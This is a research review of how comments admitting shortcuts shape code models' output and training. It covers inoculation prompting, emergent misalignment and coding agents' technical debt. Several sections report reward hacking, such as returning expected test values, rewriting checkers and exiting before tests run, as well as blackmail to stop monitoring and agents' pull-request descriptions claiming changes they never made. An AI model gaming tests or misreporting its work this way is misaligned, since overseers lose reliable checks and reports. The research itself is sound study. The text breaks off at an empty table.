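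In one of the 82 functions that Copilot got right without help, the developer had written "TODO error checking on filehash" above code that uses a file's hash, a kind of checksum, to build a download request. Given only the docstring, Copilot added the missing check without being asked, rejecting any hash that is not 64 characters long.

A fix can still introduce a new fault. The new function requires a hash to have 64 characters, which is right for SHA-256, a common type of hash, but it would reject every valid hash of another length. In the division example, the repaired function returns 0 when the divisor is zero, so the program continues with a wrong number instead of stopping with an error. The labellers counted both as fixes because they checked only whether the admitted fault was gone.

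### Admissions elsewhere in the file

Developers rarely paste a TODO comment into a request for new code. More often, the assistant reads the comments already in the file. Witte tested this situation with The Heap and three small models, SmolLM2, StarCoder2 and Mellum, which range from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model had to write a missing comment or method from the code above it. The ten test cases varied in whether the file contained an admission and how far it was from the gap.

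In the best-controlled comparison, the models wrote the same methods twice, once with the file's admissions and once after a program removed them. Scores were slightly better with the admissions, and the outputs were often nearly identical. Witte concluded that nearby admissions have a negligible effect.

The other comparisons are harder to interpret. The models did better on methods further from an admission, and mostly did best in files without any. But those methods tended to be shorter, and short methods are easier to reproduce. The models also have more preceding code to use for methods later in a file.

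This result does not contradict the Copilot experiment, because the comments were rarely about the code the models had to write. Witte read 40 of the files with admissions and found only six where the comment was directly above the missing method. Two of those six comments described a problem that the method could have solved, and the model wrote an incorrect method both times. Witte therefore mostly tested whether an unrelated admission earlier in the file affects the code a model writes, and found little effect.

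The scores are also a poor measure of shortcuts because they record how closely the model's text resembles the developer's original. If the developer skipped a check, a model that skips it too scores better than one that adds it. The slight advantage of keeping the comments could therefore mean either that the models wrote better code or that they copied flawed code more closely. In one of Witte's examples, StarCoder2's method does exactly what the original does but scored only 0.04 out of 1 on one measure because it left out the developer's comments.

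Witte also ran the experiment with code visible on both sides of the gap, but those results are invalid because a programming error left the answer in the text shown to the model. This was the only part of the experiment that could have shown whether a comment below a method influences what the model writes for it.

### Commented-out code

*Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does cover text on both sides of the gap, though it concerns old code that developers have disabled by turning it into comments. The researchers found such code in 13.09% of the files in 6,403 popular Python projects. They then took 1,000 files with a defect that CodeQL, an automatic analysis tool, had detected. They cut out the defective lines, put them back as a comment near the gap, and asked Copilot and another assistant, Cursor, to fill the gap. Both assistants ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which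 are now old models.

The table shows how many of the 1,000 outputs had the original defect when the disabled code was one line below the gap. For the last two columns, the researchers either tagged the disabled code "<Vulnerable>" or told the assistant not to refer to it.

| Assistant and model | No disabled code | Disabled defective code | With a "<Vulnerable>" tag | With an instruction to ignore it |
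|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 567 | 494 | 471 |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 630 | 638 | 567 |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 499 | 513 | 390 |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 751 | 725 | 714 |

The largest increase at any position was 58.17%, from 416 defective outputs to 658. In Copilot, disabled code below the gap raised the number of defects by 44% to 58%, and disabled code above it by only 5% to 13%. Cursor had no such pattern. The researchers suspect that Copilot gives extra weight to the text after the gap. The assistants did more than copy the disabled code, because the number of defects still rose when the researchers deleted its second half.

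The "<Vulnerable>" tag is the closest thing in these experiments to a HACK comment, since it marks code as bad without giving an alternative. It clearly helped in only one of the four rows and made almost no difference in two others, so a short warning did not reliably lead the models to write different code.

The instruction worked better than the researchers' summary suggests. They report that it reduced defects by at most 21.84%, but that is a share of all defects, including those the models would have written anyway. In the first row, the disabled code added 173 defective outputs and the instruction removed 96, or 55% of the increase. The share was 29% for Claude in Copilot and 23% for Claude in Cursor. For GPT-4o in Cursor, the instruction removed the whole increase and some of the ordinary defects.

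In related work on program repair, *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that comments generated from buggy code did not help bug-fixing models and could mislead them by reinforcing the faulty behaviour.

Commented-out checks may have the opposite effect to commented-out defects. Huang and colleagues commented out faulty code, but a developer who bypasses a test usually comments out the correct part, such as an assertion. If assistants reuse commented-out code, they might restore the assertion. In the checksum example, the programmer deleted the call, so the only remaining hint is the unused `expected_checksum` parameter. The idea that commented-out checks help is speculation, because the study did not include them and explicitly excluded TODO comments.

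### Newer models and bypassed checks

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-prompt experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is a master's thesis, *Prompt Engineering with Requirements in GitHub Copilot* (Shiervani, 2025), which reused 88 of the 380 comments after Copilot had moved to GPT-4o. Copilot received the whole file and a prompt to solve the issue described in the comment. Shiervani judged that it solved 56 of the 88 issues and failed on 24. In the other eight, it fixed the problem but ignored something the project's developers had asked for elsewhere.

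Shiervani found that adding related project discussions to the prompt did not help. Copilot solved 50 with one group of documents and 55 with three, and many of the documents were irrelevant. Copilot sometimes edited the wrong part of a long file and could break a program when the TODO comment was ambiguous.

A success rate of 56 out of 88 is far higher than the early Copilot's 66 out of 380 with a TODO comment in its prompt. It is also far higher than the rate in an earlier study of automatic repair, *Towards Automatically Addressing Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, in which Mastropaolo, Di Penta and Bavota (2023) found that their best model fixed about 2% to 8% of admitted debts. Better models are probably part of the reason, but the tasks and the standards of success were also different. Shiervani never ran the code, and used only comments that were still in their projects years later and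 had enough related discussion.

The direct instruction is probably the more important difference. A model told to resolve a TODO comment treats it as a task, whereas a model that merely finds one in the file has to work out what it implies. The distinction also matters for security. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) found in *Hidden in the Comments* that code models mostly comply when a comment asks for insecure code, but a developer who admits a shortcut is not asking for another one.

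There also seems to be no published test in which the comment admits a bypassed check. These experiments involve missing documentation, missing features and faulty lines, rather than a check that somebody switched off. More broadly, *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* reports that there are no standard benchmarks for the technical debt in code written by language models.

Such a test would not be hard to build. A researcher could give a model a project that already contains one file-loading function and ask it to write a second one for a different kind of file. The existing function would come in four versions:

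| | The function verifies the checksum | The function skips the checksum |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | Ordinary careful code | Silent bypass |
| Comment such as "skip for now" | Outdated admission | Admitted bypass |

The researcher would record whether the new function verifies its file and whether the model writes an excuse. Comparing the two versions that skip the checksum would show what the comment adds to the bad example, and comparing the two that verify it would show whether the comment has an effect when the code is sound. If the model normally skipped the check in 10% of its functions and the comment raised this to 15%, the researcher would need roughly 700 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly twice as many as OBrien and colleagues used, but a program could do most of the labelling by giving each new function a damaged file and checking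 whether it raises an error.

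## Does marking an example as bad stop a model from learning it?

The experiments with TODO comments used models that were already trained, so they don't show whether admitting a shortcut in a comment changes what a model learns from it. Nobody seems to have tested this by training a model on real code whose comments admit a bypass. Researchers have trained models on other bad examples, with the behaviour labelled as wrong, requested or excusable. Some labels made almost no difference, while others nearly eliminated the behaviour.

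### Code marked "DO NOT USE"

Enkhbayar's experiment comes closest to testing a HACK comment, because the label was part of the code the model learned to write. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with about three billion parameters, on several sets of examples. One set presented code with security holes as correct. Another put this kind of code under warnings like "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE", in passages about what to avoid. Each set also included clean code. Enkhbayar then asked for functions that are easy to write insecurely, such as database queries and login checks.

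| Training examples | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with a copied warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code under a warning | 76.7% | 100% |
| Descriptions of security holes, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Mentions of them in fiction and news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is not statistically significant, and Enkhbayar concludes that warnings give essentially no protection, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The paper doesn't give the number of outputs, but every rate for insecure code is a multiple of one in 30, so there may have been only 30 per condition. With 30 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect on the rate of insecure code runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 14. The result rules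 out a near-total reduction in insecure code, but not a moderate one. Detecting a true difference of 6.7 points would take about 560 outputs per condition.

Enkhbayar also offers an explanation based on internal activity in a different model, Gemma-2-2B. One component associated with code execution was about equally active whether the model wrote insecure code with a warning or without one. The tests of possible remedies are also hard to connect to the main result, because they seem to have started from a much lower rate of insecure code than 76.7%. In those tests, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that said security doesn't matter raised the rate from 7% to 20%.

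The most useful finding may be in the last column of the table. Every output of the model trained on warnings contained a warning, including the 23.3% that did not contain insecure code, so the model learned to write the warning more reliably than the flaw. The experiment therefore could not show what the model would write without a warning, whereas the models in more successful experiments did write without one.

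### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting puts the label in the request instead of in the answer. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on Python problems with solutions that cheat by returning the one value a visible test expects. The ordinary and inoculated versions of the training data had the same solutions. The ordinary prompts contained the problem and the test, while the inoculated prompts also asked for the cheating, for example by saying that the code should work only on the given test and fail on all other inputs.

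After training, the researchers removed the instruction and ran the model's new solutions on the visible test and two hidden ones. Averaged over five training runs, the inoculated models cheated less and solved more problems than the ordinary models. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than before training, although every solution it had trained on was a cheat. The researchers think it still learned correct Python and how to follow instructions from those solutions.

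One of the four instructions resembles a developer's excuse. It says that the only thing being judged is whether the test passes, "even if this means not writing a general solution". All four worked better than training normally and asking for a general solution only at test time. Four unrelated instructions, such as not to write any C#, worked much worse. So the training instruction has to be about the cheating, not just unfamiliar.

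Khalifa and colleagues tried the method in reinforcement learning on models that had learned to cheat from a few examples during fine-tuning. The training prompt told the models that they could rewrite the checking function so that it accepted any answer. With this sentence in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on nearly 100% of attempts. When the researchers removed it, they cheated on almost none. The models could still cheat, but they rarely did unless the prompt mentioned the loophole.

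In this experiment, inoculation lowered the share of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved properly early in training, and the share only partly recovered. Forbidding the cheating in the training prompt lowered it more. A strict prohibition reduced cheating but also brought the share of correct answers down to zero, and a milder one left that share at about 40%. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning gave the best result, with about 78% correct.

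Inoculation has not always worked. Jose and Stastny replicated the benefit in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), but they mention another group that found no measurable benefit in the models it tried. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

### Why might asking for a behaviour weaken it?

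A separate paper with the same main title, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), gives a possible explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained without a special prompt learned both habits. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers think the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, so training changed the model's general habits less.

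The loss function from pretraining shows how this could work for skipped checks. If a model gives a skipped check a probability of 1%, the loss on an example that skips the check is −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, and training pushes the model towards skipping more often. If the prompt has already raised the probability to 90%, the loss is only 0.15 bits, and the example barely changes the model.

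The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In four settings, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction produced the bad behaviour before training and how well it worked as an inoculation. But in the experiment with Qwen-2-7B, the instructions reduced cheating after training even though none of them had made the model cheat beforehand. The researchers suggest this model had not yet learned to follow instructions.

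Tan and colleagues also found that a label can get its meaning from earlier training. They taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker with an assistant called Alice, who writes in capitals. This matters for HACK comments because a model trained on a lot of public code has already learned what usually follows one.

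### Does an excuse stop the behaviour from spreading?

Training a model on one bad habit can produce others. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

One of Betley's control experiments used the same insecure code, but the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as showing students on a security course what to avoid. Models trained on these examples did not develop the wider misbehaviour. The proposed explanation is that a model can write insecure code for a class without any bad intention, so the examples don't suggest that the assistant is malicious.

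Some of the same researchers later found that this protection can fail. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples. The models almost never gave misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When the same questions appeared in a prompt about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either prompt. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% misaligned answers with the teaching prompt.

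These percentages are for answers to unrelated questions, not for insecure code. An excuse could stop a habit from spreading without removing the habit itself, and Tan and colleagues observed this when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without that prompt, the model showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour but still wrote insecure code. The researchers suggest it did so because their prompt described malice rather than insecure code. In Wichers and colleagues' experiment, the prompt described the cheating itself, and the cheating decreased. So inoculation may mainly protect against whatever the prompt describes. A comment such as "skip for now" describes the skipped check, so any protection it gave would probably apply to skipping checks.

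The protection can also fail when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues found that their inoculated models gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back the wider misbehaviour in models inoculated against it, even though the prompt describes the opposite behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt recovers more of the suppressed behaviour if the model's internal state after reading it is closer to its state after the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted recovery better than similarity between the prompts' texts.

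A comment that promises to restore a check might lead a model to skip checks, because similar comments accompanied skipped checks in its training data.

### Quality tags in pretraining

The experiments so far all used fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on pretrained models. Korbak and colleagues tested labels in pretraining itself by putting a "good" or "bad" tag before each line or sentence. For the code experiment, they trained a model of 124 million parameters on 1.5 million Python files (3.32 billion tokens) and used a style checker to choose each line's tag. They kept the badly scored lines in the training text so that the model could learn from them without imitating them.

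How the researchers used the model after training matters as much as the tags. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that they started each output with the "good" tag and set the probability of the "bad" tag to zero, so the model could never write it. In the code experiment, the model could still write a new "good" tag before each line. Enkhbayar's model had no such restriction and put a warning in every output.

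Korbak and colleagues also compared pretraining with tags to ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. Pretraining with tags worked as well or better, sometimes much better. They concluded that teaching a model the right behaviour from the start is more effective than having it learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it.

Later work has extended the idea. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts information about each document before its text and tests the method at the scale of modern pretraining. *Introspective X Training* (2026) uses five quality labels, from "low" to "high", or a written critique of the document, at every stage of training. A critique is closer to a HACK comment than a tag is, because it gives a reason. The model also learns to predict the label or critique, just as a model in pretraining learns to predict a developer's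 comment.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) put the label inside the text, as a code comment is. A script inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful passages, with markers making up 5% of each passage's length, and never used it in safe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure discards continuations that the model predicts are likely to lead to the marker. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested the timing of such measures. Introducing them midway through pretraining gave the safest models with ordinary text generation, while introducing them at the beginning was best with the search procedure.

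All these methods need mostly accurate labels. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of inaccurate ones by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted answers. In one version, a label in the prompt correctly described each answer's slant, for example as strongly progressive. In another, they shuffled the labels at random. They then tested all the models with the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training.

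| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Trained on slanted answers without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |
| Not trained on slanted answers | 82.0% |

Random labels did not help, but correct labels restored nearly half of the even-handedness the model lost when trained on slanted answers. Developers' comments probably fall somewhere between random and correct labels.

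### Documents that call cheating acceptable

Jose and Stastny tested whether teaching a model the excuse in advance, rather than putting it in the prompt, would protect the model in later training. They had a model write about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary text.

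The documents seemed to work. The model described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and rated its own cheating solutions more highly. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. It could pass the tests by ending the program before they ran or by returning the expected values. The models that learned to cheat eventually did so on nearly every problem.

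The researchers measured wider misbehaviour by averaging ten scores, including how often a model blackmailed someone to stop a monitoring system or framed a colleague. Reading the documents made this misbehaviour worse. The four cheating models that had read them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five that had not. In contrast, a prompt saying that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour kept the scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

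Jose and Stastny think the documents could not break a link between cheating and general misbehaviour that the model had already learned in pretraining, and may have strengthened it. A second experiment supports this by showing that documents can create a new link. The researchers wrote about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, a link the model did not already have. After the model learned to cheat, it gave many more answers of that kind to ethical questions. They used only one model and one training environment, and 200 million tokens is very little compared with pretraining.

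O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success by combining documents with a label. They invented a new word for a "quarantine" mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that misbehave in this mode and behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a prompt saying that it was in quarantine. Without that prompt, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not read the documents. Wider misbehaviour fell from 41% to 17%. The prompt did not help without the documents.

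The method did not work reliably with models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more. Prompts that resembled the quarantine prompt also brought back some of the misbehaviour. Still, the experiment suggests why the documents in *Shallow Beliefs* may have failed. O'Brien's documents gave meaning to a label that was present during the harmful training and absent afterwards, whereas Jose and Stastny's offered a general excuse, with no label to separate training from later use.

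*Believe It or Not* (2025) studied false facts rather than bad behaviour. It trained models on documents that contained false claims and clear statements that the documents were false. These disclaimers weakened the models' belief only when the claims were egregious, although the models easily recognised the disclaimers when asked. Models that only pretended during training that the claims were true did not come to believe them. As with Enkhbayar's warnings, a statement beside the bad material did much less to prevent learning than a prompt or role that explained why the model was producing it.

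### Why do the results differ?

One obvious difference is where the label was during training. In fine-tuning, researchers usually train a model to predict only the answers. If the label is in the prompt, the model learns how to answer when the label is present, but it doesn't learn to write the label. If the label is in the answer, the model learns to write both the label and what follows it. Pretraining doesn't separate prompts from answers, so the model learns to predict all of the text, including the label.

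| Experiment | Where the label was in training | The label during testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkhbayar | In the model's answers | The model wrote it every time | About as much insecure code as without a label |
| Wichers and colleagues | In the prompt | Absent | Less cheating |
| Khalifa and colleagues | In the prompt | Absent | Almost no cheating |
| Khalifa and colleagues | In the prompt | Present in the prompt | Nearly 100% cheating |
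| Korbak and colleagues | In the pretraining text | "Good" supplied, "bad" blocked | Less bad text |

The label's position alone cannot explain the results, because Korbak's models learned to predict the quality tags, as Enkhbayar's model learned to write warnings, and the tags still worked. The table fits a simpler rule that a label suppresses bad behaviour when it marks the bad examples in training and is absent when the model is used. A label in the prompt is easy to leave out later, but if the label is in the answer, someone has to stop the model from writing it.

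By this rule, Enkhbayar's model failed because it wrote the warning itself and then wrote what usually came after it. It resembles the model in the earlier probability example that writes admissions as often as developers do and skips just as many checks. If Enkhbayar had blocked the warning, the rate of insecure code might have fallen a lot. This is an inference, because no published experiment seems to have moved the same label from the prompt to the answer while keeping everything else the same. The experiments also differ in model size, data and behaviour, and a model of three billion parameters may be worse at interpreting warnings than GPT-4.1.

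The wording of the labels is a less likely explanation. "DO NOT USE" forbids the code and an inoculation prompt asks for it, but both signal that bad code comes next. If inoculation works by making bad examples unsurprising, a warning in the prompt should work too.

A label's effect may also depend on whether the data include good examples without it. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs with a meaningless string in the prompt and 6,000 secure ones without it. The model then misbehaved only when the string was present. In another experiment, all the training examples were insecure and every prompt contained the string, which gave no protection. A meaningless label therefore needs a contrast with unlabelled good examples, while a label whose meaning the model has already learned can work without one. HACK comments have both advantages, since models have already learned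 what the word means and most code has no such comment.

### Which of these cases does an admitted bypass resemble?

In pretraining, a comment admitting a bypass is most like the quality tags. The model learns to predict the comment as part of the text, and the training data contains a great deal of careful code without comments for contrast. But the comments label code less completely than the tags do, and nobody normally stops the finished model from writing HACK. Without that restriction, the closest result is Enkhbayar's, in which the model reproduced both the warning and the flaw.

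Even unlabelled bad code may affect a model only in certain situations. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on an unlabelled mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the share rose to 22.3% when prompts asked for the answer as a Python string, so the coding format itself worked as a label. A model trained on a lot of code whose comments admit a skipped check might similarly write careful code most of the time and skip checks mainly in files that look like those where developers skipped them.

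In fine-tuning, the answer depends on who writes the comment. Three versions of the checksum example show the difference:

- The user's file already contains "HACK: checksum fails on CI, skip for now", and the model's answer is the code that follows. The comment is part of the prompt, as in inoculation prompting, and the model should learn to skip the check mainly when such a comment is present.
- The user asks the model to leave out the check for now because the server's copy of the file is being replaced. This is like the teaching control. The request explains the shortcut, so the model has less reason to learn that assistants are careless.
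- The user asks only for a working build, and the model's answer deletes the check and adds the HACK comment. The model learns to write both the excuse and the shortcut, as in the experiment with warnings.

Inoculation prompting works because the label disappears after training, so the first two versions are less reassuring than they sound. Researchers can delete an instruction from their own prompts, but they can't delete HACK comments from users' files. A model that has learned to skip checks only near such comments could therefore skip them in files where a developer has already disabled something. For a user who wants a second, careful function in the same file, this could be worse than no inoculation at all. *Conditional misalignment* found such an effect with one set of training examples, which taught GPT-4.1 to take on Hitler's identity when it saw a particular format. Models trained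 without inoculation claimed to be Hitler in 31% of responses, while inoculated models did so in nearly 100% when the inoculation prompt was present.

A fairly small experiment could test whether the comment's position matters. Researchers would fine-tune three copies of one model on the same mix of careful code and functions missing a checksum call, with the same HACK comment accompanying every function that lacks the call. The comment would appear in the user's prompt for the first copy and in the answer for the other two. For the third copy, training would ignore the model's predictions for the comment's words, so the model would read the comment without learning to write it. The researchers would then ask each copy for new file-loading functions, once normally and once with a program that blocks comments admitting a skipped check. If the models skip checks because they learn to write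 the comment, only the second copy should skip many checks, and it should skip fewer when the program blocks the comment. If it skips just as many with the comment blocked, it learned the shortcut as ordinary code despite the label.

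## What do coding agents write when they take a shortcut themselves?

Language models now add code to the same kind of public projects whose comments they trained on. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself, and many developers let agents submit pull requests. These models have finished training, so their comments show which habits remain, but not which stage of training produced them.

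### Admissions that agents write

Only one study seems to have examined the technical debt that agents admit in their own comments. Brahmi, Ouni and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Self-Admitted Technical Debt Generated by AI Coding Agents*, sorted 525 of these comments into 34 topics in ten categories. Most concerned unfinished requirements or design faults, as most human admissions do. The agents' comments were slightly more technical than human ones, but both often described a problem without explaining how to fix it.

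Some topics were new or more prominent in the agents' comments, namely infrastructure, build pipelines, dependencies on other software, and the interpretation of requirements in a developer's prompt. Admitted bypasses are most likely to appear in the pipeline comments, because pipelines run a project's tests and can block a change that fails them.

Brahmi and colleagues took the comments from AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five coding agents, so attributing each comment to an agent depends on how AIDev's creators identified the agents. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) lists the GitHub searches they used. They identified Devin by its account name; Codex, Copilot and Cursor by the first part of the branch name; and Claude Code by the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

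These signs identify the author of a pull request, but not of each comment in it. According to *AIDev* (2026), the collection stores 711,923 changes to individual files, so researchers can see which comments a pull request added. But a developer can add commits to an agent's pull request, and an agent can move an old function to a new file along with its TODO comment. In both cases, the agent could be credited with an admission it didn't write. Such cases are probably a minority, but they would make agents' comments seem more like human comments than they are.

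*AgenTag* (2026), a study of how to recognise agents by their behaviour, points out that AIDev has code changes for the agents' pull requests but not for human ones. The human comments in the comparison must therefore have come from another source, and a slight difference in technical detail could reflect different projects, languages or years. Codex also opened 64.9% of the 33,580 pull requests in the part of AIDev that *AgenTag* covers, so a result about "agents" may mostly describe Codex in 2025.

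There is little evidence on admitted debt in AI-written code. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve related studies from 2024 to 2026. Only one besides Brahmi's is about admitted debt, and it covers comments written by people.

### What developers write about AI-written code

In *TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) searched public Python and JavaScript projects for comments with phrases such as "generated by ChatGPT". They found 6,540 different comments from November 2022 to July 2025, of which 96 contained TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX. They read those 96 and kept the 81 that both mentioned real use of AI and admitted technical debt.

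Test debt made up 17 of the 81 comments (21%), compared with 2.09% in the hand-labelled Java collection. The 95% confidence interval for the newer figure is roughly 14% to 31%, so chance alone can't explain the gap. But the way the 81 comments were selected weakens the comparison.

Developers who note that ChatGPT wrote a function and add a TODO often do so because nobody has checked the function yet. A typical comment is "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". Developers who tested the code and found it sound have little reason to write anything, and the search misses AI-written code with no note about its origin. The sample therefore overrepresents test debt, whether or not AI makes test debt more common.

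The two collections differ in other ways too. People read the Java comments one by one, whereas Al Mujahid and Imran looked only at comments with one of four tags, in two other languages. In other collections, the share of test debt ranges from 0.4% to 8%, so the 2% figure is not a firm baseline. To show a trend, researchers would have to apply the same search to code from different periods, or to AI-written and other code in the same projects.

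The 81 comments are more useful as evidence of how developers describe AI's role. In 34 of them, developers were unsure about AI-written code that seemed to work, in 22 they blamed the AI's code for a fault, and in 19 they described AI as helping to repair technical debt. One developer wrote "TODO: Copilot suggested this function (I have no clue what the regex is doing)". This developer doesn't know whether the code is right, whereas one who writes HACK usually knows that the solution is poor.

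It can also be hard to tell whether a person or a model wrote the admission. One commented-out function has the description "TODO created by Gemini" and only prints "TODO implement me". Al Mujahid and Imran treat this as a developer's note about unfinished AI code. But Gemini may have written the printed TODO itself, as the early Codex model did in one of its samples.

### Faults that agents leave without comment

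Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for faults in the code instead of admissions. They collected 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. They ran automatic analysis tools on each changed file before and after the commit and counted the issues the commit introduced. They found 484,366 issues, in 9.1% of the commits.

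Of these, 89.3% were maintenance problems such as unused variables, 6.0% were errors that could make the program fail, and 4.7% were security problems. The assistants fixed slightly more maintenance problems than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

The most common issue, with 41,374 cases, resembles a bypassed check. The code catches almost any kind of error and may then continue as if nothing had happened. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote code that loads a data file and ignores any failure, so the program continues without reporting an error, as the edited checksum function does. The lines that Liu and colleagues reproduce include no admission by the agent.

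The ratio between the two studies' counts, about one admission for every 900 issues, means little because the studies cover different code and the tools flag many things that nobody would bother to admit, such as an unused variable. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of the issues by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms. They did not record whether a comment admitted the issue.

The count of issues also leaves out some bypasses. Liu and colleagues excluded test files, where disabled tests would be, and the count would miss silenced warnings. A better measure would be the share of the 41,374 cases of over-general error handling that have an admission beside them. It would give a first estimate of how often agents admit this kind of shortcut.

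It would not show whether agents are less candid than people. Liu and colleagues chose not to compare the commits with human ones, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace in the project's history. Their method finds only AI use that someone or something has disclosed. They compare this limit to that of research on self-admitted debt.

At the end of the study, 22.7% of the traceable issues were still in the code. The share was similar for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) and less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that developers remove most of these issues early or not at all, although the share for issues between those ages ranged from 19.4% to 28.2%. Some removals were not repairs, since an issue also disappears when a developer deletes or rewrites the file.

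### Descriptions that do not match the code

Agents also describe their changes in pull requests. A misleading description could help a shortcut get through review, because many reviewers check code by reading it. Jahan and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, and 89.8% said they regularly verified AI-written code, but more did so by manual review (78.1%) than with automated tests.

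Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for such descriptions in 23,247 pull requests from AIDev. They gave each one a score,

*s* = 0.3*a* + 0.4*b* + 0.3*c*,

where each part runs from 0 to 1. The value *a* is high if the length of the description fits the size of the change, *b* if the types of file it mentions really changed, and *c* if its wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a mismatch. A description that mentions new tests when no test file has changed can fail because of *b* alone, since the other two parts add up to at most 0.6.

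By this measure, 406 of the descriptions (1.7%) did not match the code. Two researchers checked 600 pull requests by hand. Of the ones flagged by the score, 74.2% were real mismatches, and these made up 54.8% of all the mismatches the researchers found. If these rates hold for the whole collection, the true number is about 406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550, or 2.4%. This correction is rough because the researchers did not choose the 600 purely at random.

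Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes it had not made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only placeholder text or were incomplete.

Many of the descriptions that claim missing changes probably come from unfinished work. Copilot opened 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers merged only eight of those. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the change is not empty and to look for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Maintainers merged 115 of the 406, only about 0.6% of all the merged pull requests in the study.

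Descriptions that leave out changes are closer to silent bypasses, but the score would miss a small bypass. If an agent deleted the checksum call and wrote "Fix failing build", the score would probably be close to 1, because the short description fits the small change, mentions no unchanged file types, and is worded like a bug fix. But the description would omit the deletion, which a reviewer needs to know about. So the 1.7% is not an estimate of how often agents conceal shortcuts.

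### What models write beside code that fakes a pass

Researchers can rarely tell which code in ordinary projects an agent wrote to get around a check. Reward hacking experiments make this easier because the researchers know which tricks the tests allow. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, researchers at Meta gave four models flawed tests. A solution could get past these tests by, for example, ending the program early or changing the reported results.

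Each model had to write brief reasoning before its code. The researchers counted a solution as a confirmed hack if it used a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning described the exploit openly, left it out or gave it a false purpose. The table shows the share of confirmed hacks that were described openly, grouped by what the models had read about the exploits.

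| Model | Prompt asks for hacking | Prompt describes the exploits neutrally | Prompt forbids hacking | Exploits appear only in earlier training documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
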